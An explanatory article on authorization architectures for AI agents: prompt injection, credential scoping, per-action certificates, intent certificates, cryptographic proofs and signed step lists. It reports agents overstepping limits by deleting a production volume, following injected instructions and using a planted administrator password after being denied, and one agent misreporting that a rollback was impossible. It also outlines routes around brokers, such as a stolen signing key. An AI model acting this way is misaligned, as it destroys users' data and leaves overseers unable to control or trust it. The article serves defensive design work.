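An attacker who isn't a user can still direct a language-model agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent presents a valid credential and the payment goes through. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of problem as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use. The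 payment service can confirm who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

Capabilities alone don't solve this, because the model still has to choose which one to use, and hidden text can influence that choice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, so he doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends limiting what the agent can do, and likes a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading strangers' emails would then have no access to the payment tool. The rule is sound, but it rules out much of what people want an email assistant to do.

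The PocketOS agent resembled Hardy's compiler in that it used authority meant for domains while doing a staging task. But no attacker misled it, and Crane himself was allowed to delete the volume, so the formal condition doesn't apply. Harm without an attacker seems to be more common. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The count may understate attacks, because a careful theft is harder to notice than a deleted database. Even so, defending only against hidden instructions would not have prevented most of these incidents.

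### Would narrower scope have prevented it?

This was largely a simple mistake with a simple remedy. Crane's token should have been narrower, because a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume, however badly the agent reasoned.

It is less clear whether Railway offered a suitable token for the work Crane intended. A workspace token would not have helped, since Railway's *Access groups* advises treating one as equivalent to administrator access. If the domains belonged to the live service, a staging token could not have managed them, and a production token might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists permissions by role for outside applications, but none for domains alone. The closest fit may be the editor role in Railway's *Project Members*, which allows changes to a project's settings but not "destructive actions such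 as deleting services".

Kaya and colleagues measured how much it helps to narrow an agent's permissions. They gave four small open models the same database tasks, first with the access in each system's quick-start instructions and then with a restricted role. The table shows how many of 432 trials permanently destroyed protected original records. It doesn't count trials that lost only the backup copy.

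| Database system | Quick-start access | Restricted role | What the restricted role withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 | Commands that empty a whole database |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 | Deleting records or whole topics (streams of records) |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 | Dropping or emptying whole tables |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 | Dropping or emptying whole tables |

The restricted role worked where it withheld the operation that did the damage. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, it still let agents delete rows, which many applications need to do. In a task about freeing disk space, some agents tried to drop or empty a table, failed, and then deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In about half of the PostgreSQL losses, the agent followed an instruction hidden in a support note and deleted cancelled orders, which the role also allowed.

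The experiment also reproduced PocketOS's problem with a second credential. The researchers planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted roles used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. This was rare overall, but Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it. Larger models may behave differently, though the PocketOS agent ran on Anthropic's flagship model at the time.

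Restricted roles are still worth having. They stopped most deletions of the backup copy, and where the researchers could measure the effect on ordinary tasks, success fell by at most nine percentage points. But a company also needs a way to undo mistakes that the role allows. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four database systems, 68 caused permanent loss without preparation, and none did with the vendors' minimum backups. The test favored the backups, because the researchers made each one just before the mistake, with no new data in between.

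The backup has to be outside the scope of any credential the agent can reach. PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, but Railway restored the data from off-site copies. Replit's customer was also lucky, because the platform's rollback feature restored his database even though the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible.

Backups can't undo a payment or recall an email containing customers' details. Limiting a credential's scope can't prevent damage when the agent needs the harmful operation to do its job, as an agent that cleans up old records needs to delete them. Crane's first demand after losing his data was that every destructive operation require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

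## Certificates issued for a single proposed action

Crane's token worked for any operation on his account. A certificate for a single action permits one operation on one target with fixed parameters, so an agent that found one in a file could at most make a change that somebody had already approved. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how a company could issue such certificates for changes to its servers and networks. The agent has no credentials and can only propose changes. A separate program, the broker, has the credentials and makes a change only if the change comes with a valid certificate.

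### From a proposal to a certificate

He and Yu follow one proposal through the system. An operations agent notices slow connections and proposes a firewall rule that would let traffic in on port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic.

1. A compiler turns the proposal into a typed contract, a record with fixed fields for the operation, its target and the way to undo it. This contract adds a rule for port 443 to the firewall group "sg-01", and deleting the rule undoes it.
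2. A collector gathers the evidence for the change, in this case the speed readings, the current firewall settings and an incident ticket, and computes a hash of it all.
3. A scorer rates the possible consequences. The firewall rule gets 8.5, which puts it at the highest level of risk an agent may take on.
4. A policy engine chooses the approvals that this level requires.
5. Several validators, which are review programs that should run on different AI models, each sign a vote. The security validator can veto the change. Human operators then sign too.
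6. The "airlock", the gateway that controls admission, checks all of this and signs the certificate.

The certificate contains the contract, the evidence hash, the score, the approvals, the policy version, a validity window and the identity allowed to carry out the change. Each approval covers the contract and the evidence hash together, so nobody can reuse it for a different port. If the agent instead asks to open port 22, the remote-login port, to the whole internet, the security validator vetoes the request and the airlock issues no certificate.

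### The consequence score

The score is a weighted sum of five estimates:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

C is the contract. B is the blast radius (how many systems the change affects), P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing it, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers tune by replaying past incidents. When the evidence is uncertain, they favour a higher score. He and Yu give no values for the weights or for the cut-offs between levels.

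| Level | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Reading only |
| L1 | Batch of restarts | The agent drafts, an operator submits |
| L2 | Restart of a service that stores no data | Automated policy check |
| L3 | Adding servers, undoing a release | Validators and evidence |
| L4 | Firewall change, log export | Validators, human signatures, revocation checks |
| L5 | Deleting audit logs | Never allowed |

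A weighted sum can be low even when one estimate is very high. Suppose each estimate runs from 0 to 10 and every weight is 0.2. Deleting the only copy of one customer's records might get 1 for blast radius, 0 for privileges, 4 for data, 10 for irreversibility and 0 for uncertainty, a total of 3.0. Opening a port on a test network, which an engineer can undo in seconds, might get 5, 4, 3, 0 and 6. That totals 3.6, so the deletion could get the lighter review.

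As a safeguard, He and Yu let a policy impose requirements on a whole class of actions, whatever the score. For example, they would bar agents from ever deleting databases. These fixed rules probably matter more than the formula, since the worst actions are usually easy to name in advance.

### The broker's seven checks

The broker repeats much of this work just before it acts:

| Check | What the broker compares | If the check fails |
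|---|---|---|
| Signature | The certificate and the airlock's public key | Rejects |
| Contract match | The requested change and the contract in the certificate | Rejects |
| Validity window | The current time and the permitted times | Rejects |
| Revocation epoch | The certificate's epoch number and the current one | Rejects, fail-closed for L3 and L4 |
| Policy epoch | The certificate's policy version and the current one | Rejects |
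| State drift | The evidence and the live system | Rejects, fail-closed for L3 and L4 |
| Credential issuance | The target and a temporary identity limited to this change | Rejects |

The revocation epoch is a counter, and each certificate records the counter's value at the time of issue. A controller raises the counter when something goes wrong, such as an intrusion or a leaked key. This cancels every unused certificate with the old value, without anyone having to list them.

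In the firewall example, suppose the airlock signs the certificate at 14:00, when the epoch is 7. At 14:02 the security team discovers an intruder and the controller raises the epoch to 8. When the agent asks the broker to open the port at 14:03, the signature is genuine and the validity window is still open, but the broker refuses because the certificate's epoch is lower than the current one. It would also refuse if a colleague had changed the same firewall group since 14:00. In either case, the agent has to propose the change again.

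The drift check can miss a very recent change. He and Yu note in their later paper on the broker that a cloud service may take a while to report its latest state.

None of the seven checks directly prevents an agent from reusing a certificate. Suppose a certificate permits an agent to add ten servers. If the agent presents it twice within the validity window, the broker might add twenty, unless the drift check detects the first ten. The later design prevents reuse with a single-use number, which the broker reserves before it contacts the cloud service. If the broker then crashes and can't prove that the action didn't happen, it treats the certificate as used. The later design also rejects a contract if neither the cloud service nor a compulsory checkpoint can enforce every limit in it.

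### The prototype's results

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for data handling. Three engineers had labelled each contract with the correct decision and approval path. He and Yu ran the whole set five times, so the 2,500 admission attempts cover only 500 different contracts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Admission with a policy check alone, median | 1.84 ms |
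| Admission with three validators, median | 185 ms |
| Admission with three validators, 95th percentile | 380 ms |
| Broker's check of signature and revocation epoch, median | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a new epoch to reach the brokers, 95th percentile | 12.4 ms |
| Agreement with the engineers on the approval path | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Fewer human approvals than if people reviewed everything | 68.2% |

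The designers ran these tests themselves on a single workstation, with simulated cloud services and replayed or synthetic evidence, and they call the results preliminary. New epoch numbers did not travel over a real network, so the 12.4 milliseconds is weak evidence of how fast a company with data centres on three continents could cancel a certificate. The 0.15 milliseconds also excludes the time needed to read the live state of a real firewall, which is likely to be one of the broker's slower tasks.

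The accuracy figures are more informative. If the 0.4% is a share of all attempts, there were ten unsafe admissions, and a company whose agents proposed 1,000 similar changes a day could expect about four a day. The scorer disagreed with the engineers on about 16 of the 500 contracts, but He and Yu don't report how many of those got a lighter review than they needed, which is the dangerous kind of error. They also list several existing controls as baselines, including ordinary access permissions, but publish no unsafe-admission rates for them, so these results can't show whether the certificates are a large improvement on ordinary permissions.

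They have since tested the broker on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes clusters.

### When the broker doesn't know the current epoch

He and Yu present one rule as an invariant, meaning that it must hold every time the broker executes a certificate Ω:

Execute(Ω) ⟹ ρ_rev = ρ_active ∧ t_exec ∈ T_valid

The certificate's epoch must match the active one, and execution must occur within the validity window. The rule makes no exception for minor changes. However, He and Yu specify fail-closed behaviour only for L3 and L4, the two highest levels at which an agent may act, and they mention revocation checks only for L4 in their list of levels.

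The two can mostly be reconciled. The broker presumably rejects a certificate it knows to be stale at any level, and the levels matter only when it can't find out the current epoch. He and Yu write that the broker rejects all L3 and L4 changes in that case. They don't specify what happens at L2, but they seem to mean that the broker goes ahead.

If so, the invariant can fail. Suppose the broker loses contact with the revocation controller at 14:02, and at 14:03 the security team raises the epoch from 7 to 8 because someone has hijacked the agent. At 14:04 the agent presents an L2 certificate from epoch 7 to restart a service. The last epoch the broker received is 7, so it restarts the service.

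One restart does little harm, and refusing every restart during an outage could stop an agent from fixing it. So an exception for L2 is reasonable if the levels are right. But the scorer that helps set the levels isn't one of the design's trusted components. A hijacked agent that had collected fifty L2 certificates could also keep restarting a service until customers couldn't use it.

He and Yu's later broker makes no exception for L2, so it comes much closer to satisfying the invariant. A company that wants to keep the exception should restrict the invariant to L3 and L4, so that nobody relies on a guarantee the broker doesn't provide. Even then, He and Yu's first design lets brokers store the epoch number for a limited time, during which the guarantee applies only to the stored number.

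### Certificates based on the user's request

He and Yu's certificate records that an organisation approved a change, regardless of who wanted it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead bases its certificate on the user's request. A server reads the user's message and issues a short-lived intent certificate that lists the kinds of action requested, the records involved and any limits. The server then checks each of the agent's tool calls against that certificate.

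If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading and summarising. The server hides the export tool from the agent, even if the agent's ordinary credential allows exports, and refuses the call if the agent tries it anyway. A hidden instruction in an attachment can't add exports to the certificate, because the server derives the certificate only from the user's message. A request to find duplicates and delete the one the user picks needs two certificates, and the server issues the deletion certificate only after the user chooses a record.

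The user sets the standard, but a classifier, which may be a language model, has to interpret the request. Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate can never extend the operator's existing permissions, however badly the classifier errs, provided every call goes through the server. They can prove that an action stays within the user's request only if the classifier also read the request correctly and the server correctly predicted the action's effects.

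The classifier was the weak point in Zhu and Wang's tests. Three open-weight models identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang then tested the models as part of the whole system. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for human review and executed none. Of these drafts, 24 went beyond the amount or the record the user had specified, and the certificate had no limit tight enough to catch it. The other 16 were deletions disguised as new entries.

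The system executed nothing unsafe, but this is limited evidence of how well it works because it also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. Of those trials, 36 ended as drafts, and 67 failed because the model sent a malformed request. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they had no matching run without intent certificates. In a scripted test, the underlying system executed nothing unsafe even without the certificates.

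Zhu and Wang reanalyzed the same trials and found that stricter handling of limits would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the number of legitimate drafts accepted from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so new attacks might get past the rules.

### Proof that an action meets a formal rule

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to each important action. The policy's author or the system's operator writes the rule in formal logic. A compiler translates it into equations, and the agent, or a program working for it, proves that the action satisfies them. The receiving system checks the proof without repeating the agent's work, trusting the agent, or relying on anyone's judgement of whether the action complies.

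In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is zero if either is zero.

Take an invented rule for refunds: the refund r must equal the amount owed, d, and the account number n must be 17 or 42. It becomes

(r − d)² + (n − 17)² × (n − 42)² = 0

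A $9 refund of a $9 debt to account 42 gives 0 + 625 × 0 = 0, so the agent can prove that the refund complies. A $90 refund gives 81² + 0 = 6,561, so no valid proof exists. The check would catch an error that a $100 limit on refunds would miss.

The proof can also keep some data private. The agent could prove that a customer's balance covers a payment without revealing the balance.

Gabbay says that such a proof shows only that the action satisfies the rule as compiled, not that the rule was wise or that the compiler had no bugs. The proof also relies on the recorded facts, so if the refund system records a debt of $90 by mistake, the agent can prove that a $90 refund complies. Gabbay's certificate has six fields, for the policy, the action, its public data, two items that identify the proof system, and the proof. None is an expiry date or a single-use number, so the rule or the public data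 would have to include one to prevent someone from presenting the same proof twice.

The proposal has no full implementation yet and no measurements of how long the proofs would take. It suits payments and other actions with precise rules. It fits less well when an action calls for judgment, such as opening a port during an outage, because nobody has a formula for whether that is a sensible response.

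### A person's signature on one action

Under Ganesan's human-signed mandates, some actions need fresh approval, which works like a certificate for a single action. Before the agent publishes a software package, for example, a separate program called the authenticator sends a summary to the approver's phone. The approver confirms it with a passkey, a login key that people unlock with a fingerprint or face. The signature covers the exact action, the service's random number and a counter, so nobody can reuse it.

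The signature proves that somebody with the approver's passkey approved this action. Approvers use their own judgement to decide what to approve. Ganesan expects this step to stop the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through the packages those developers maintained, because the worm would need a person's approval each time it published. He bases this on analysis of the incident and hasn't tested it.

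The passkey signs a hash that people can't read, so the approver relies on the authenticator to summarize the action accurately. Ganesan places the authenticator outside the agent's control for reasons like this. He leaves approvers who knowingly approve harm out of scope, and he doesn't know whether people will read the prompts carefully.

Approvers would face a similar burden in He and Yu's system, even though it cut human approvals by 68.2%. If agents proposed 200 changes a day in the same mix, people would still review about 64. The system shows approvers the contract and the evidence instead of a long transcript of the agent's reasoning, which should help. But He and Yu concede that people under pressure may still approve careless changes.

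| Design | What a valid certificate proves | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | The airlock approved this change on this evidence under this policy | The organisation's policy authors, validators and operators |
| Zhu and Wang | The server read the user's request as allowing this kind of action | The user, through a classifier, within the operator's limits |
| Gabbay | The action and the data supplied satisfy a formal rule | The policy author or operator |
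| Ganesan | The holder of a passkey approved this exact action | The human approver |

A company could combine proofs and signatures, for example by requiring a proof that a payment amount matches the invoice, plus a manager's signature if the payment exceeds $10,000.

### False evidence and wrong rules

All four designs depend on information that a certificate can't verify. He and Yu's airlock rejects unsigned or malformed evidence, but they list false evidence from an authorised source as a remaining risk. Suppose an attacker takes over the monitor that measures connection speeds and makes it report an outage. The agent proposes opening a port, the validators find the change reasonable, and a person signs it, all based on false evidence with a genuine signature.

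The broker's drift check may not help, because in He and Yu's later design the airlock and the broker get evidence from the same monitors. If a monitor gives the same false reading twice, the broker detects no drift. Reading the firewall's settings directly would reveal a change to the firewall, but it wouldn't reveal that the outage was invented. For high-stakes changes, a company should require evidence from two sources that don't share software or passwords.

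A wrong rule is harder to catch because every component enforces it correctly. If an approved payee list still includes a supplier that has closed, and someone else has taken over its account, Gabbay's proof will be mathematically sound but the money will go to the wrong person. Validators might notice something odd, but He and Yu warn that models with similar training may all miss the same mistake.

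### Harmful sequences of approved steps

He and Yu motivate their design partly with an agent that opens a firewall, expands an account's permissions, rolls back a release and exports logs. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but together they expose customers' data. Yet their airlock evaluates one contract at a time, using its evidence and the current state of the system, and the score has no term for earlier contracts. Validators would learn about earlier steps only if the collector included them in the evidence. The ledger keeps a full record, but investigators would usually read it after the damage was done.

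Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, have a person sign the whole sequence in advance. For a quarterly report, the list might tell the agent to fetch three sets of records, draft the report, wait for a human review, and send the approved version to two named people. The signing software builds the list from the end:

block_i = step_i + H(block_{i+1})

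Each block contains one step and the hash of the next block. The person signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks. If anyone later changes, removes or reorders a step, the hashes no longer match. The gate releases one step at a time and refuses any tool call that doesn't fit that step, so an instruction hidden in the tax records can't make the agent email the report to a stranger.

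Weng and colleagues tested this with 85 cases in which hidden text tried to change transaction details such as the payee or the amount. Without protection, the attack succeeded in every case with GPT-4o-mini and in about half with DeepSeek-Chat, but it never succeeded with the signed list. In 30 simulated office tasks, hidden instructions misled the unprotected agent six times and the protected one never. The protection also reduced the agent's performance when there was no attack. It fully completed four of the 30 tasks instead of five, and its average utility score fell from 49.0% to 40.5%.

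The method works only if somebody can write down the steps beforehand. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely, such as research and coding assistants. When an agent is looking for the cause of a bug, its fourth step depends on the result of the third. Even with a fixed list, the person who signs has to notice if two steps, such as steps 3 and 9, are dangerous together.

For open-ended agents, cumulative limits seem more practical. The gate could count how many records an agent has exported or how many servers it has added that day, and send the next request to a person once the total passes a set limit. This would catch an agent that repeats one kind of action too often, but it would miss a harmful combination of different actions.

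### Routes round the broker

He and Yu's proof that an agent can't change anything without a certificate assumes that the agent has no other way to change the infrastructure. The token in PocketOS's files would have broken that assumption.

*Proof of Execution* (2026), a related design that certifies agents' actions, makes such assumptions explicit. Its guarantee sets an upper limit on the chance of error, with separate terms for failures of deployment, incomplete records and inaccurate clocks. The paper also shows that records will be complete if a single component holds all the credentials for making changes. This is more realistic than a guarantee that holds only on a perfectly configured system, but a company would still have to estimate the terms, and its estimates would leave out any old passwords it had forgotten.

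Emergency access is a deliberate way around the broker. In their first paper, He and Yu want emergency changes to go through the airlock too, with narrow, short-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards. In the later paper, they put emergency accounts outside the agents' path, with separate logins and audits. The later arrangement is more realistic, because people may need to repair the airlock itself. It also means some accounts can change production systems without a certificate, so the company has to keep the passwords for those accounts away from every agent.

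An attacker could also target the system that issues the certificates. Someone who steals the airlock's signing key can write a contract for any change and fill in the current policy version and epoch. The broker would find a valid signature, a matching contract and no drift, so it would make the change.
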